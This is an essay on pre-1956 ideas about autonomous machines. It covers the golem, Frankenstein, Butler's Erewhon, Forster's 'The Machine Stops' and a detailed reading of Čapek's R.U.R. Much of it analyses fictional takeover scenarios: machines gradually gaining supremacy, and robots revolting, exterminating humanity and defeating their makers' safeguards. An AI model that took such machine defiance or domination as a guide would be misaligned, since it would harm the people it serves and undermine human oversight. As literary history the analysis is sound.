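# Robots, machine purposes and the imitation game: ideas about autonomous machines before 1956

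## What had people said about self-acting machines before 1920?

Stories and arguments about machines that act on their own are much older than computers. Between the 1860s and the mid-1950s, novelists, playwrights, engineers and mathematicians worked out in some detail what such machines might do, mostly when nobody could build one. They kept asking whether a machine would do what people want, and how people could tell from the outside.

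An *autonomous machine* is a machine that chooses its next action without a person ordering each step. The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word *robot* in a 1920 play, for manufactured workers he imagined as living matter. People later came to use it mostly for metal machines. The *alignment problem* is the problem of making a machine pursue what people actually want. The *assessment problem* is the problem of judging from a machine's behaviour what it can do, what it is and what it aims at. Writers before 1956 did not use these last two terms, and a reader who applies them to old texts can easily find more there than the writers intended.

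The main dates are these:

- 1863: Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, publishes a newspaper letter on the evolution of machines. He expands it in his novel *Erewhon* in 1872.
- 1909: The English novelist E. M. Forster publishes "The Machine Stops".
- 1920: Čapek publishes his robot play, *R.U.R.*
- 1942: The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov states his Three Laws of Robotics in a short story.
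- 1947: Jack Williamson, another American, publishes "With Folded Hands", about machines that protect people from everything.
- 1948: The mathematician Norbert Wiener publishes *Cybernetics*, on control and communication in animals and machines.
- 1950: The British mathematician Alan Turing proposes the imitation game, a typed conversation in which a machine tries to pass for a human being.
- 1956: The Dartmouth workshop meets.

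The Dartmouth workshop was a summer meeting of researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Its organisers used the name "artificial intelligence" in their 1955 funding proposal, and the new field kept it.

### The golem and Frankenstein's creature

Two stories about artificial servants were already circulating when Butler wrote. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God. It usually cannot speak, and it does what its maker tells it. Jacob Grimm printed a version in 1808 in which the golem does the housework but grows larger every day. To stop it, the maker must rub out the first letter of *emet* ("truth") on its forehead, which leaves *met* ("dead"). One man lets his golem grow so tall that he cannot reach its forehead. He orders it to pull off his boots and rubs out the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls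 on him and kills him.

The best-known golem belongs to Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague. In a collection that the Polish rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, Loew's wife sends this golem to fetch water without telling it when to stop, and it floods the house. This is an example of *literal obedience*, which means carrying out the words of an order in a way that defeats what the person giving it wanted. The flood happens because the order doesn't fully express what Loew's wife wants and because Loew stops the golem too late, not because the golem means any harm.

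In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the central fault is the maker's neglect rather than a misread order. Victor Frankenstein gives his creature life, takes fright at the sight of it and runs away, though he has a duty to guide it. He leaves it no orders. The creature learns to speak by listening to a family through a wall, tries to befriend them, meets with horror and turns to murder. Its aims form after it is made, in response to how people treat it. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Frankenstein. He starts to build it a mate but destroys her because he fears the pair might have children and endanger the human species.

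### Butler's argument

Butler left the maker's mistakes out of the story. He had sailed for New Zealand in 1859, the year Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and read the book soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey drawn mainly from sources in English, Taylor and Dorin (2018) put Butler first among the writers who applied Darwin's ideas to technology. The American botanist Asa Gray had drawn a similar analogy in 1860, when he explained natural selection by asking readers to imagine boats that could breed.

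Butler's argument starts from variation and selection. He wrote that every machine descends from the lever, and that the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, showed how fast machines had developed. People select among machines much as natural selection acts on plants and animals, by keeping and improving the designs that are useful to them and abandoning the rest. Watches developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. In the novel, an antiquary examines the traveller's tobacco pipe and concludes that the little knob under the bowl is a rudimentary organ, the remains of a rim that once kept a hot pipe from marking the table.

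Some of the changes that users favour let a machine run with less attention. Butler, in *Erewhon*, pointed to steam engines that oiled themselves, signalled to the men tending them when they needed something, and regulated their own strength through a governor, a device that reduces the steam supply as the engine speeds up. He expected this "self-regulating, self-acting power" to become for machines what intellect had been for people. He was extrapolating a long way from a governor, and he was contradicting a well-known opinion. Ada Lovelace had written in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

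In Butler's *Erewhon*, the writer whose treatise the traveller translates argues that people depend on machines to survive. If they lost every tool and all knowledge of how to make more, he says, they would be extinct in six weeks. Stokers, colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships spend their working lives feeding engines. No one can abandon machines alone, because whoever neglects the best ones "is left behind in the race of competition". Butler wrote of the machines' wrath and rewards, but rivalry between people is enough to keep them dependent.

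From there, machines gradually gain supremacy, with no single event marking the change. In the treatise's words, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," and the desires of people and machines never openly clash. Butler compares people's future relation to machines with that of dogs and horses to people. They will probably live well, since the machines will still need them for repairs, for fuel and for producing new machines. He presented this comfortable prospect in an assumed voice in 1863, but in the novel he gave it to the treatise's complacent opponents.

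Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, treats this dependence on machines as the center of Butler's case. It is the strongest part, but it has an obvious gap. People depend on air, as Butler himself remarked, and air does not rule them. Butler also needs the claim that dependence removes the power to choose otherwise, which he only partly supplies. Each buyer gets the loom or engine he wants, but together the purchases produce a way of life that no one chose or controls, and that no one can leave without ruin. This problem is quite different from a machine misunderstanding its orders, since each of Butler's machines does what its user wants.

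The Erewhonian author also takes on the standard objections:

- **Machines cannot reproduce.** Neither can red clover, he answers, without the humble bee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. Each part of a steam engine has its own "breeders" in other machines, so that an engine is more like a city than an animal.
- **Machines have no will of their own.** Nor has the engine driver. He stops where his masters have told him to stop, and he obeys them for food and warmth, much as the engine runs on coal and water.
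- **Machines are not conscious.** A mollusc is barely conscious, and conscious creatures came from a planet that once had none. Present machines worry him less than the speed at which they change.
- **People's moral influence will keep machines in check.** He thinks it will never be safe to place much trust in a machine's moral sense.

The clover reply is the weakest of these, because an engineer designs better machines, while a bee only carries the clover's pollen. In 1910 an American newsletter objected on similar grounds to another writer's comparison of machines with organisms, saying that technology changes only through conscious human selection. Butler could have answered that Darwin himself reasoned from pigeon breeders to nature, though according to Atmore that step was one of the things Butler was mocking. The answer about moral sense is more striking, because in 1863 Butler had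 forecast the opposite, that machines would be superior to people in self-control and free of greed and jealousy. He gave no evidence for either view, and did not explain in the letter or the novel how anyone would find out which was right.

*Erewhon* also contains a rival theory. A second Erewhonian author argues that machines are detached limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal". A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, machines are not a separate race that could take over, but they may weaken their owners. Because machines even out differences in strength, weak bodies survive and pass on their weakness, and the human body may itself eventually become a rudimentary organ.

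### The remedy, and how seriously Butler meant it

The remedy proposed in The Press is "war to the death" against machines. People must destroy every machine and return to their primeval condition. On this view, any objection that this is impossible proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

The Erewhonians try a milder form of this. The treatise asks them to destroy all the improvements of the past three hundred years. After years of wrangling they settle on 271, which narrowly condemns a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. The struggle between machinists and anti-machinists is said to have killed half the population, and the anti-machinists won it with newly invented weapons. The treatise had warned that suddenly withdrawing steam would be like doubling the population without increasing the food supply.

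In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, Butler called the takeover by machines an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed for fun and "without a particle of serious meaning". He had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by analogies with nature. On 30 May he assured Darwin that he would clear the matter up in the preface to the new edition, where he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted at another book without naming it.

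Butler had a motive for this denial, since reviewers had taken the chapters as an attack on Darwin, whom he admired. Some scholars therefore set it aside. The book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, also by Taylor and Dorin, treats the Erewhonian treatise as representative of Butler's own thinking because it grew out of his earlier essays. But Butler's letter to Darwin also covers the origin of the idea, so the earlier essays cannot settle the question. The novel also gives reason to doubt a literal reading. Its narrator says that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery" and describes them as people who sacrifice common sense to logic whenever a philosopher appears.

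Still, Butler kept returning to the subject for nearly ten years, in a second newspaper article, an essay in a London paper in 1865 and then the novel. In the novel's 1901 preface he wrote that the view of machines in that second article led him to the theory of heredity in his later book *Life and Habit*, which he believed "quite sound". Marcus Hartog, introducing a 1910 reissue of Butler's *Unconscious Memory*, also saw the machine chapters as foreshadowing Butler's biology. So Butler took the kinship of machines and organisms at least partly seriously, but there is no good evidence that he wanted anybody to break a machine. Atmore calls the question moot.

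Later readers have often taken the 1863 letter at face value. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), began a timeline of ideas about catastrophic risk from AI with the letter and presented it as a straightforward warning. In January 2025 the letter circulated on social media as an early call to pause or stop AI, as TechSpot reported. Turing, who cited *Erewhon* by name in 1951, understood the joke better. Parts of the argument may still be sound even though its author offered it as an example of false reasoning, so readers have to test each step.

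### Machines without keepers, and people without skills

In Butler's account, machines need people, and people do the selecting. Alfred Marshall, later a founder of modern economics, dropped both conditions in a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. His "Machine" has a brain made of wheels and learns by association. Whenever two wheels turn together, the Machine links them with a loose band, and each repetition tightens the band until one wheel can turn the other. Marshall wrote that such a device could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions and build slightly varied copies of itself. The copies that found fuel most easily would last longest, with no buyer choosing among them. A very powerful one, he thought, might even "dig for its own coal". The paper stayed unpublished until 1994, so it can have had little influence on later writers, but it shows that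 a reader of 1860s psychology could already suggest how a machine might form habits.

George Eliot focused on consciousness instead. In a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), her narrator imagines machines that repair and reproduce themselves, put first labourers and then thinkers out of work, and finally inherit a planet on which nothing is conscious. Butler believed that she had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* allows that the resemblance may be a coincidence, since Eliot moved among scientists who were discussing the same ideas.

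E. M. Forster acknowledged learning from Butler. "The Machine Stops" takes up only Butler's concern with human dependence on machines. People live underground, each in a small cell, and a worldwide Machine supplies them with air, food and music and shows them one another's faces on a glowing plate. They seldom leave their rooms and have come to dislike touching anyone. Vashti, who lectures on music to an audience she never meets, is content with this life. Her son Kuno climbed out to the surface, but the Machine's repair apparatus caught him and dragged him back. He tells her that people built the Machine to do their will and that "we cannot make it do our will now".

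Forster's Machine supplies the comfort people ask for and does not plot against anyone. Over the generations each attendant learns his own part of the work better and his neighbour's part less well, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Then small things go wrong. The music develops a jarring noise, the bathwater smells, and the beds fail to appear. People complain to a committee and, when nothing improves, get used to the faults. By the time they hear that the repair apparatus needs repair, nobody knows how to mend it. The air fails, the lights go out, and the underground population dies in the tunnels. A few exiles who already lived on the surface without the Machine survive.

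## Why do the robots in Čapek's R.U.R. revolt?

In *R.U.R.*, which Čapek wrote in 1920, artificial workers kill every human on Earth except one, whereas people in Forster's story die because the Machine they depend on breaks down. While the robots surround the house, the directors of the company that makes them argue about what caused the revolt but never agree.

Many English readers know the play only in an altered form. Čejková (2023), in *The upcoming book "R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life"*, described Paul Selver's 1923 version as probably the most used English translation. A New York company had already staged it on Broadway in October 1922. Selver's version leaves out a robot leader called Damon and gives some of his lines to another robot, Radius (Kinyon, 1999, *The Phenomenology of Robots*). *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (Blackbird, 2022) describes three different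 English texts with a 1923 copyright, two of which lack the long speech that closes the play. The quotations below come from David Wyllie's translation, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 2010), which includes both Damon and the speech.

### How the Rossums made robots

Harry Domin, the factory's director general, tells the story to a visitor, Helena Glory. Old Rossum, a scientist, went to a remote island to study marine life. In 1932 he discovered a substance that behaved like living tissue but had a different chemistry. He set out to make a complete human being from it, including the appendix and tonsils, because he wanted to prove that God was unnecessary. After ten years he had a creature that lived for three days.

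Old Rossum's nephew, young Rossum, wanted something he could manufacture. He thought it ridiculous to spend ten years making a man, so he shut his uncle up in a laboratory and redesigned the human body himself. He reasoned that playing the violin and going for walks don't help anyone to weave or do sums. Domin says the best worker is "the cheapest worker", meaning the one with the fewest needs, so young Rossum left out everything that did not contribute to work. His robots can repeat a twenty-volume encyclopedia word for word but never have a new idea. They feel no pleasure and almost no pain, cannot taste their food, do not fear death and cannot have children. Hallemeier, who studies their behaviour for the company, says that they have no will of their own.

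The factory makes the robots much as other factories make cars. Mixers prepare the dough for a thousand robots at a time, a spinning mill produces nerves and veins, and an assembly line joins the parts. The new robots then learn to speak, write and do arithmetic, and the company ships fifteen thousand a day. Each costs 120 dollars, replaces two and a half human workers and lasts twenty years at most.

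Helena cannot tell robots from people. She thinks Domin's typist, Sulla, is a living girl whom the company has forced to pose as a robot. Domin offers to have Sulla cut open to prove otherwise, and Sulla does not object. Helena then mistakes the human directors for robots and urges them to want a better life. The directors have no better test. They are confident that robots have no feelings because they know what young Rossum left out of the design, but they can rely on that knowledge only while the design stays the same.

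### What people wanted from robots

Domin wants to abolish toil. He expects robots to produce so much wheat and cloth within ten years that everything will be free, leaving people nothing to do except perfect themselves. Alquist, the head of construction, tells him near the end that nobody else in the company shared this dream, since young Rossum thought of his millions and the shareholders think of their dividend. Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) quotes this exchange to support reading the play partly as a story about the profit motive destroying humanity. Busman, the commercial director, is proud that bread now costs two cents a loaf, and cheerfully mentions that factories that don't buy robots are going bankrupt. Butler thought this same pressure would keep people tied to their machines.

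In the ten years between the opening scene and the revolt, workers who have lost their jobs start smashing robots, people arm the robots for self-defense, and the robots kill many of the attackers. Governments then turn robots into armies. On the morning of the revolt Helena, now married to Domin, reads in a newspaper that robot soldiers have massacred more than seven hundred thousand people, and she notices that a human commander gave the order.

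Women have also stopped having children. Dr Gall, the head of research, says that mankind is no longer needed, and Alquist blames a life in which nobody has to make any effort. Neither describes a physical cause, and Čapek seems to intend the sterility as a judgement on how people live. Humanity is therefore already dying out while the robots still obey, and would have died out more slowly without a revolt.

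### From robot cramp to the manifesto

The first sign of trouble comes in the opening scene, long before anyone alters the robots' character. Hallemeier says that every so often a robot stops work, smashes whatever it is holding or grinds its teeth. The company calls this "robot cramp" and destroys the robot. Domin thinks it is a production fault, while Helena is sure it is a soul. Domin tells her that Gall is experimenting on the problem, but Gall says he has not started yet because he is busy with nerves for feeling pain.

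Gall adds pain so that robots will protect themselves automatically. Without it, damage means nothing to them, and they push their hands into machines or smash their own heads. He admits that pain will not make them any happier, but it does give a robot a reason to care what happens to it, which young Rossum had carefully avoided. Years later, one of the rebels tells Alquist that robots stopped being machines through "pain and horror". It is hard to say how much this change contributed to the revolt, because Čapek does not specify how many robots received the new nerves.

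Gall made a larger change three years before the revolt. Helena had begged him for years to give the robots souls. She was afraid of them, and she thought that if they were a little more like people, they would understand people and could not hate them so much. Domin replies that nobody could hate man as much as man does. Gall told her he could alter only the body, and he mainly altered the robots' "level of irritability". He loved Helena, and he told none of his colleagues about the change. He admits he had foreseen that it might lead to something like the revolt.

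One of these altered robots is Radius. Gall gave him the biggest brain in the world, and Helena found him a place in the library so he could read everything. On the morning of the revolt he starts smashing moulds and grinding his teeth, and the staff tie him up. When Helena asks whether anyone has harmed him, he mentions no injury but says that people only give orders and talk unnecessarily. She promises him authority over other robots, and he replies, "I wish to be the master of people."

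Gall then examines Radius, checking how his eyes respond to light and sticking a needle into his hand, which makes him wince. Gall concludes that the outburst was not robot cramp and might have been some kind of defiance. When Helena asks whether Radius has a soul, Gall says he doesn't know. Ten years earlier, smashing things and grinding teeth had looked like a mechanical fault. Gall lets Radius go, though his tests of reflexes and pain cannot show him what Radius will do next.

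By then robots in the French port of Le Havre have formed a union and appealed to all the robots of the world. The mail boat *Amelia* reaches the island exactly on time, which the directors take as proof that the revolt has failed. But it is carrying weapons for the robots, and the only post on board is bundles of their manifesto. In it the robots declare man their enemy and a parasite. They tell all other robots to exterminate mankind, keep the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work, because "it is imperative that work continue". Kinyon credits Radius with the manifesto, but no character says who wrote it. Damon, Gall's best robot, seems the likelier author, since he had gone to a firm in Le Havre, where the appeal came from, and he heads the robots' government in the last act.

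### How the safeguards fail

The company's routine safeguard is to destroy defective robots. In Wyllie's translation they go to the scrap heap, while Kinyon translates the Czech word, *stoupa*, as a stamping mill. This catches only robots that visibly misbehave, and it destroys the evidence, so nobody learns what robot cramp is. It fails with Radius, who has misbehaved and expects to die, because Helena feels sorry for him and writes to Domin asking him to spare Radius. A few hours later Fabry, the technical director, is aiming at Radius from the window when Helena persuades him not to shoot. In the stage version, Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), Domin remarks that he had spared this robot's life, and Gall asks whether he thinks a robot can be grateful.

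Domin, who still believes that the revolt is over, announces a more ambitious plan. The company will build a factory in every country and make "national robots" with different skin colours and languages. People will train each robot to hate the robots from every other factory, so that they can never unite. Domin has identified a real weakness, because a single manifesto can reach every robot only if they all share a language and think of themselves as one group. But his plan would not remove the robots' wish to kill people, and it would add hatred to armies that are already committing massacres. Fabry brings in the manifesto just after Domin explains the plan.

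The directors rely mainly on old Rossum's manuscript, which contains the only full instructions for making living material. They had planned to take it aboard a gunboat, the *Ultimus*, and sail away. Because robots wear out and cannot reproduce, Domin expected them to give in after a month with the factory idle. But the robots seize the gunboat first and turn its guns on the house.

Busman then suggests selling the factory and the manuscript to the robots in exchange for safe passage for the more than thirty people alive on the island. Domin warns that people would never regain control of the robots. Fabry, Gall and Hallemeier still vote to sell, Alquist leaves it to the will of God, and Domin gives way for the sake of the people he loves. In the 1923 version, Busman also proposes shelling the factory from the ship once the robots have let them go, but Domin insists on an honest sale.

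When Domin goes to fetch the manuscript, it is gone. Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping to end the manufacture of robots so that women would have children again. Gall remembers most of the process, but not how to make two of the ingredients needed to create life.

The men had hidden the revolt and the plan from Helena to avoid worrying her, and she had hidden Gall's alterations from them. She probably would not have burned the papers if she had known that everyone's escape depended on them.

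Nobody mentions that the bargain's threat of extinction also only works on robots who mind dying out. Young Rossum's original robots would not have cared. Busman guessed correctly that these robots would, as the last act shows when they offer Alquist any price for the formula. But with the manuscript gone, Busman has only money left to offer. He runs out to the robots with half a billion in cash and dies when he touches the garden fence, which Fabry had electrified to keep them out.

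### Three explanations of the revolt

Gall blames his own change to the design. He says the robots became aware of their strength and now hate mankind. When Busman asks how many he altered, Gall says no more than a few hundred. Busman works out that this is one robot in a million and concludes that it has "practically no significance at all", and Fabry agrees.

Their reasoning is poor, because a revolt does not need many leaders. The synopsis printed with the 1923 version describes the few hundred robots Gall altered as enough to supply the ringleaders, and both leaders Čapek names, Radius and Damon, are among them. Gall's alterations do not explain why millions of ordinary robots followed these leaders.

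The ordinary robots may simply have been obeying orders. In the opening scene, the robot Marius is ready to take Sulla away to be cut open because Domin tells him to, and robot soldiers kill civilians on command. The manifesto is a list of instructions for the robots to carry out at a given signal, and when the fighting is over, Radius orders everybody back to work. On this reading, most of the robots never rebelled and only exchanged human masters for robot ones. Nothing in the play rules this out. The robots who tell Alquist in the last act that they have souls belong to a small committee, and may all be ones that Gall altered. But robot cramp suggests that Gall's change is not the full explanation, since some robots had been refusing to work years before he altered any.

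Busman thinks the robots revolted because the company made too many of them. He says a revolt was bound to happen once they were stronger than people, and no director could have prevented it because demand governs production. Every greedy little order, he says, "added its own pebble to the avalanche". Gall had told Helena much the same that morning, saying that anyone who called for an end to robot-making would be lynched because robots make life so much easier. In the 1923 version, Gall adds that universities are petitioning for limits, but the shareholders refuse and governments demand more robots for their armies.

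Demand explains well why there are so many robots and why they have weapons, and so why they win, but not why they revolt. Busman gives no reason why strong robots should want to kill anybody, just as Butler never quite explained how dependence on machines turns into rule by them. One of the rebels comes closer to giving a motive when he tells Alquist that people gave the robots weapons and so they had to become the masters.

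Busman also exaggerates how helpless the company was. The directors stopped production during the week of the revolt, and Helena ended it permanently in a few minutes by burning Rossum's manuscript. The directors could have stopped earlier, with terrible consequences for their customers and perhaps for themselves, but they did not want to. Even after the first news of a revolt, Domin planned to build more factories.

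Radius's own words best support the explanation that the robots resent servitude, since he tells Helena that he wants no master. Kinyon interprets him through the German philosopher Hegel, who described a struggle in which two people each risk death to make the other recognise him as master. The loser becomes a slave, but the master comes to depend on the slave's labour, and through that labour the slave gains independence. This fits the robots' complaint that man lives off them as a parasite. It also explains why Radius's triumph is empty, since he has killed everyone who could have recognised him as the master of people.

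The robots despise taking orders from people who do nothing, but they do not resent work. After their victory they lengthen their own working hours until they have no room left to store what they make. When Alquist asks who it is all for, they answer that it is for the next generation, which they cannot produce. They spared Alquist because he works with his hands. The robots also want to give orders themselves, and Damon tells Alquist that they learned this from people. "To be like people, it is necessary to kill and to dominate," he says, and he advises Alquist to read the history books. Helena had put Radius among books so that he could show the world that robots were as good as people, but nobody had considered what else he might learn from reading.

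Gall's alterations are therefore the most likely trigger, because they produced the leaders. The leaders' aims came partly from their position as servants and partly from human example, so no one designed those aims. The leaders would have achieved very little without the armies that governments had bought. The directors spend much of their last hour looking for someone to blame, which Busman says people do because it consoles them.

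### Primus and the robot Helena

In the last act Alquist is the only human left. The robots order him to rediscover the formula, but he is a builder and understands none of it. The robots' machines now turn out only lumps of bloody meat. Damon tells him to experiment on living robots and, when Alquist picks him, goes to the dissecting table. He screams under the knife but shouts at Alquist to keep cutting. Then he staggers out wrapped in a bloody sheet, saying that it is better to be alive.

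Alquist falls asleep and wakes to hear two young robots laughing, both made by Gall. Primus is strong. The other, modelled on Helena and named after her, is beautiful and useless for work. Alquist says he will dissect her. Primus threatens to smash his head in, then begs to die in her place. When Alquist pretends to accept, she offers herself instead. Holý (2018), in *Karel Čapek*, points out that this reverses the opening scene, where Sulla and Marius would each have let the other go to the dissecting room without concern. Alquist's test reveals more than Gall's needle did, because it shows what each robot is willing to give up. He calls them Adam and Eve, sends them out into the world and declares that life will not perish.

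Alquist has little evidence that the two robots in love can have children. Gall had said that the robot Helena would never be a mother, and another robot has just reminded Alquist that people did not make robots able to breed. Even if the couple do have children, humanity is finished, as Alquist recognises when he says that "it's only we that have passed away". The 1923 synopsis says that mankind is about to start afresh, which is true only if two loving robots count as mankind. Kinyon is uneasy about Alquist's last speech because Alquist reads out the verses of Genesis in which God gives man dominion over every living thing, and so returns to the dream of mastery that Domin had at the beginning.

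According to Holý, Čapek added the love scenes to an earlier ending in which Busman was offering the manuscript for the lives of the last people. Holý finds Čapek's later novel *War with the Newts* (1936) more powerful as a warning. In that book people exploit intelligent newts as slave labour, the newts turn on them, and no hopeful scene follows. Kinyon reports that Čapek was himself unsure about how he had ended *R.U.R.*

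The ending weakens one possible moral, that nobody should make robots more like people. Primus and the robot Helena come from the same secret experiments as Radius, so the change that gave the revolt its leaders also produced the only two robots who love each other. The ending does not weaken the play's other warnings, about arming robots and about a comfort no one will give up, because the people who ignored those warnings are all dead.

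## What did Čapek mean by the play, and how did robots become metal machines?

Čapek complained in print in 1923 that London critics were paying too much attention to his robots, and he protested in print in 1935 that they had never been machines. By then engineers, film-makers and journalists were already calling metal figures robots.

### Josef Čapek's word

The word *robot* came from Karel Čapek's brother Josef, a painter. Karel told the story on 24 December 1933 in *Lidové noviny*, the newspaper he worked for, in a short piece that appears in English as *Inventing Roboti* (Čapek and Čapek, 2022). As soon as he had the idea for the play, he ran to tell Josef, who was painting at his easel. Karel said he didn't know what to call the artificial workers, because *Laboři*, from the Latin for work, seemed too literal. "Then call them Roboti," Josef muttered. Some people claim that Josef had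 already used the word in a 1917 story, "Opilec" ("The Drunkard"), but Zunt points out in *Who did actually invent the word "robot" and what does it mean* that the word in that story is *automat*.

The Oxford English Dictionary derives *robot* from the Czech *robota*, which means forced labour or drudgery. In *Prove You're Not a Robot*, Bolton (2024), who teaches Slavic literature at Harvard, finds no support for this derivation in Karel's anecdote and thinks Josef probably just replaced a Latin root with the Slavic root of many words for work. But Karel did have *robota* in mind that year. In May 1920, six months before he published the play, he reviewed a book about work by Jindřich Fleischner and used *robota* next to "slavery" for the labour that a ruler forces on others. He also called machines "slaves of iron, sustained by coal and oil" in the review.

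*Robota* also meant the days of work that serfs owed their lord each year, until the Austrian Empire abolished the system after the revolutions of 1848. Serfs could work for themselves on the remaining days, whereas Čapek's robots have no days of their own, and young Rossum designed them not to want any.

The name Rossum is a pun on *rozum*, the Czech word for reason. Čapek translated it for English readers as "Mr. Intellectual" or "Mr. Brain". He gave the company an English name even in the Czech text, so Czech readers first encountered "robot" as a foreign, vaguely American word. The play's hero also sits at an "American-style" desk.

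### Čapek's replies to his interpreters

On 21 June 1923, G. K. Chesterton, George Bernard Shaw and Commander Kenworthy, a naval officer and member of Parliament, debated the play's meaning before a full house at St Martin's Theatre in London. The Spectator (1923) reported that Chesterton took it to be about industry and capitalism. He imagined a "super-Robot" producing exactly what he liked while everybody else starved, until the people rose up and removed him. In the play, the robots rise up and remove the people. Kenworthy found lessons in the play about the madness of war and the need for internationalism.

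Čapek answered his critics in the London *Saturday Review* that July, in a piece that Reilly (2011) lists as "The Meaning of R.U.R." He thought they had made too much of the robots, which were only a device. "I was much more interested in men than in Robots," he wrote. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, quotes him on the two inventors. Old Rossum stands for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century, and his wish to prove God unnecessary is "foolish and obstinate". Young Rossum is a modern scientist with no interest in metaphysics, for whom experiment is "the road to industrial production". Čapek called the result a comedy of science, in which "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands".

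*Karel Čapek Zitate*, on the quotation site Berühmte Zitate, also quotes Čapek as saying of conservatives and socialists alike that "all of them are right in the plain and moral sense". He thought the most dramatic thing in modern civilization was that "a human truth is opposed to another human truth no less human", whereas people usually describe social conflicts as noble truth against selfish error.

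The play's directors fit this description. Domin is right that much work is degrading, and Alquist is right that people need something to do. The novelist Ivan Klíma, in *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, traces the attitude to Čapek's wartime study of the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey, from whom he took a distrust of any system that claims to be true for everybody. So Čapek probably believed what he said and wasn't just being polite to both sides of a London debate. He didn't apply the principle evenly, however. He called old Rossum foolish in the same article, and in the play he lets only Alquist live. Klíma thinks his sympathies lay with people like Alquist, who would rather lay one brick than draw up grand plans.

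His second statement appeared in *Lidové noviny* on 9 June 1935, and is available in English as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996). He had read about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots, driven by electromagnetic waves, trample the world. He replied that his own robots contained no sheet metal or cogwheels. He had been thinking of chemistry, including the enzymes, hormones and vitamins that regulate living things, and emulsions that behave in some ways as if they were alive. He respected life too much to imagine a living cell in a test tube, so he invented a different substance from which life might have evolved by another path. He admitted that the robots acquire souls only through "considerable inaccuracy and mysticism".

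Čapek rejected "with outright horror" the thought that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in their cogwheels. He thought that believing this either overvalued mechanics or insulted life. He had meant his rebellious robots as a protest against the "mechanical superstition" of the age, but people had responded by building mechanical ones, so he claimed only "the honor that he was defeated".

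Čapek had already told English readers in 1923 that Rossum's artificial man was chemical and biological, so he had not changed his story. But he had helped cause the confusion. In his 1920 review he treated machines as slaves, and in the play Domin calls a robot "a working machine".

### Labour, war, artificial life and extinction

Much of the text supports Chesterton's reading. The workers' name suggests serfdom, the company markets them by how many people they replace, and their manifesto addresses the robots of the world much as Marx and Engels addressed the workers. Jordan links the boast that one robot does the work of two and a half men to the efficiency movement before the First World War, which measured people by their output.

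Readers who accept that the play is about labour still disagree about who the revolutionary is. Kinyon compares Radius with Čapek's portraits of communist leaders, because Radius speaks for all robots while wanting power for himself. Klíma sees Domin as the revolutionary, because he wants to remake all of humanity at once. Many of Čapek's friends had taken up slogans from revolutionary Russia, but he refused to believe that more violence would solve anything.

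The comparison with human workers breaks down in two places. Young Rossum left out the wants that make exploitation painful, so most of the robots have nothing to complain of until Gall starts changing them, and after their victory they work longer hours than before. It is also odd, in a satire on industry, that a frightened woman can destroy the secret formula by burning a single manuscript, an event that belongs to an older kind of story about forbidden knowledge. *"R.U.R." at St. Martin's* (1923), a theatre review in The Spectator, objected that mass production would require at least a hundred printed copies of the formula, and asked readers to imagine a tragedy in which Henry Ford loses the formula for his motors.

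Later writers also support Kenworthy's emphasis on war. Jordan says that the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War appalled Čapek, and Klíma calls the war the greatest shock of Čapek's generation, although a painful spinal disease kept Čapek out of the army. *Go to Hell, Robots!*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses the play alongside Otto Dix's paintings of mutilated veterans who seem to be turning into their artificial limbs, and a 1920 German anthology, *Menschheitsdämmerung* ("Twilight of Humanity"), many of whose 275 poems are angry attacks on the machine age.

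The best evidence in the play that Čapek was writing about the First World War is the robot armies, together with Domin's plan to make robots of different nations hate one another, an obvious satire on nationalism. But governments arm the robots only after industry has filled the world with them. The memory of the war may explain why Čapek imagined slaughter on such a scale, but it has little to do with young Rossum's redesign of the human body or with people ceasing to have children.

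The most recent reading starts from the robots' chemistry. The Czech chemical engineer Jitka Čejková collected a hundred short essays for the play's centenary and chose twenty, mostly by scientists, for the English volume *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life*. She studies droplets of decanol, an oily alcohol, in a solution of sodium decanoate. The droplets move towards "food", avoid poisons and find their way out of a maze, and she calls them liquid robots. Another contributor, Julyan Cartwright, writes about chemical gardens, plant-like growths that form when a metal salt is put into certain solutions, which the alchemist Johann Glauber described in 1646. Čapek wrote in his 1935 article that nature has probably not exhausted the possible ways of making life, which strongly supports this approach.

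Bolton enjoyed the volume but found it strange that scientists writing about this play said so little about the arrogance of its scientists. Only one contributor mentions the robot leader Damon. Many contributors care more about how people should treat robots than about whether anyone should have made them. Antoine Pasquali, for example, asks whether people should enslave robots or raise them as their own children. Readers who focus on what the robots are made of can also easily miss why the company makes so many. Demand from industry and governments drives production, and would do so even if the robots were steel.

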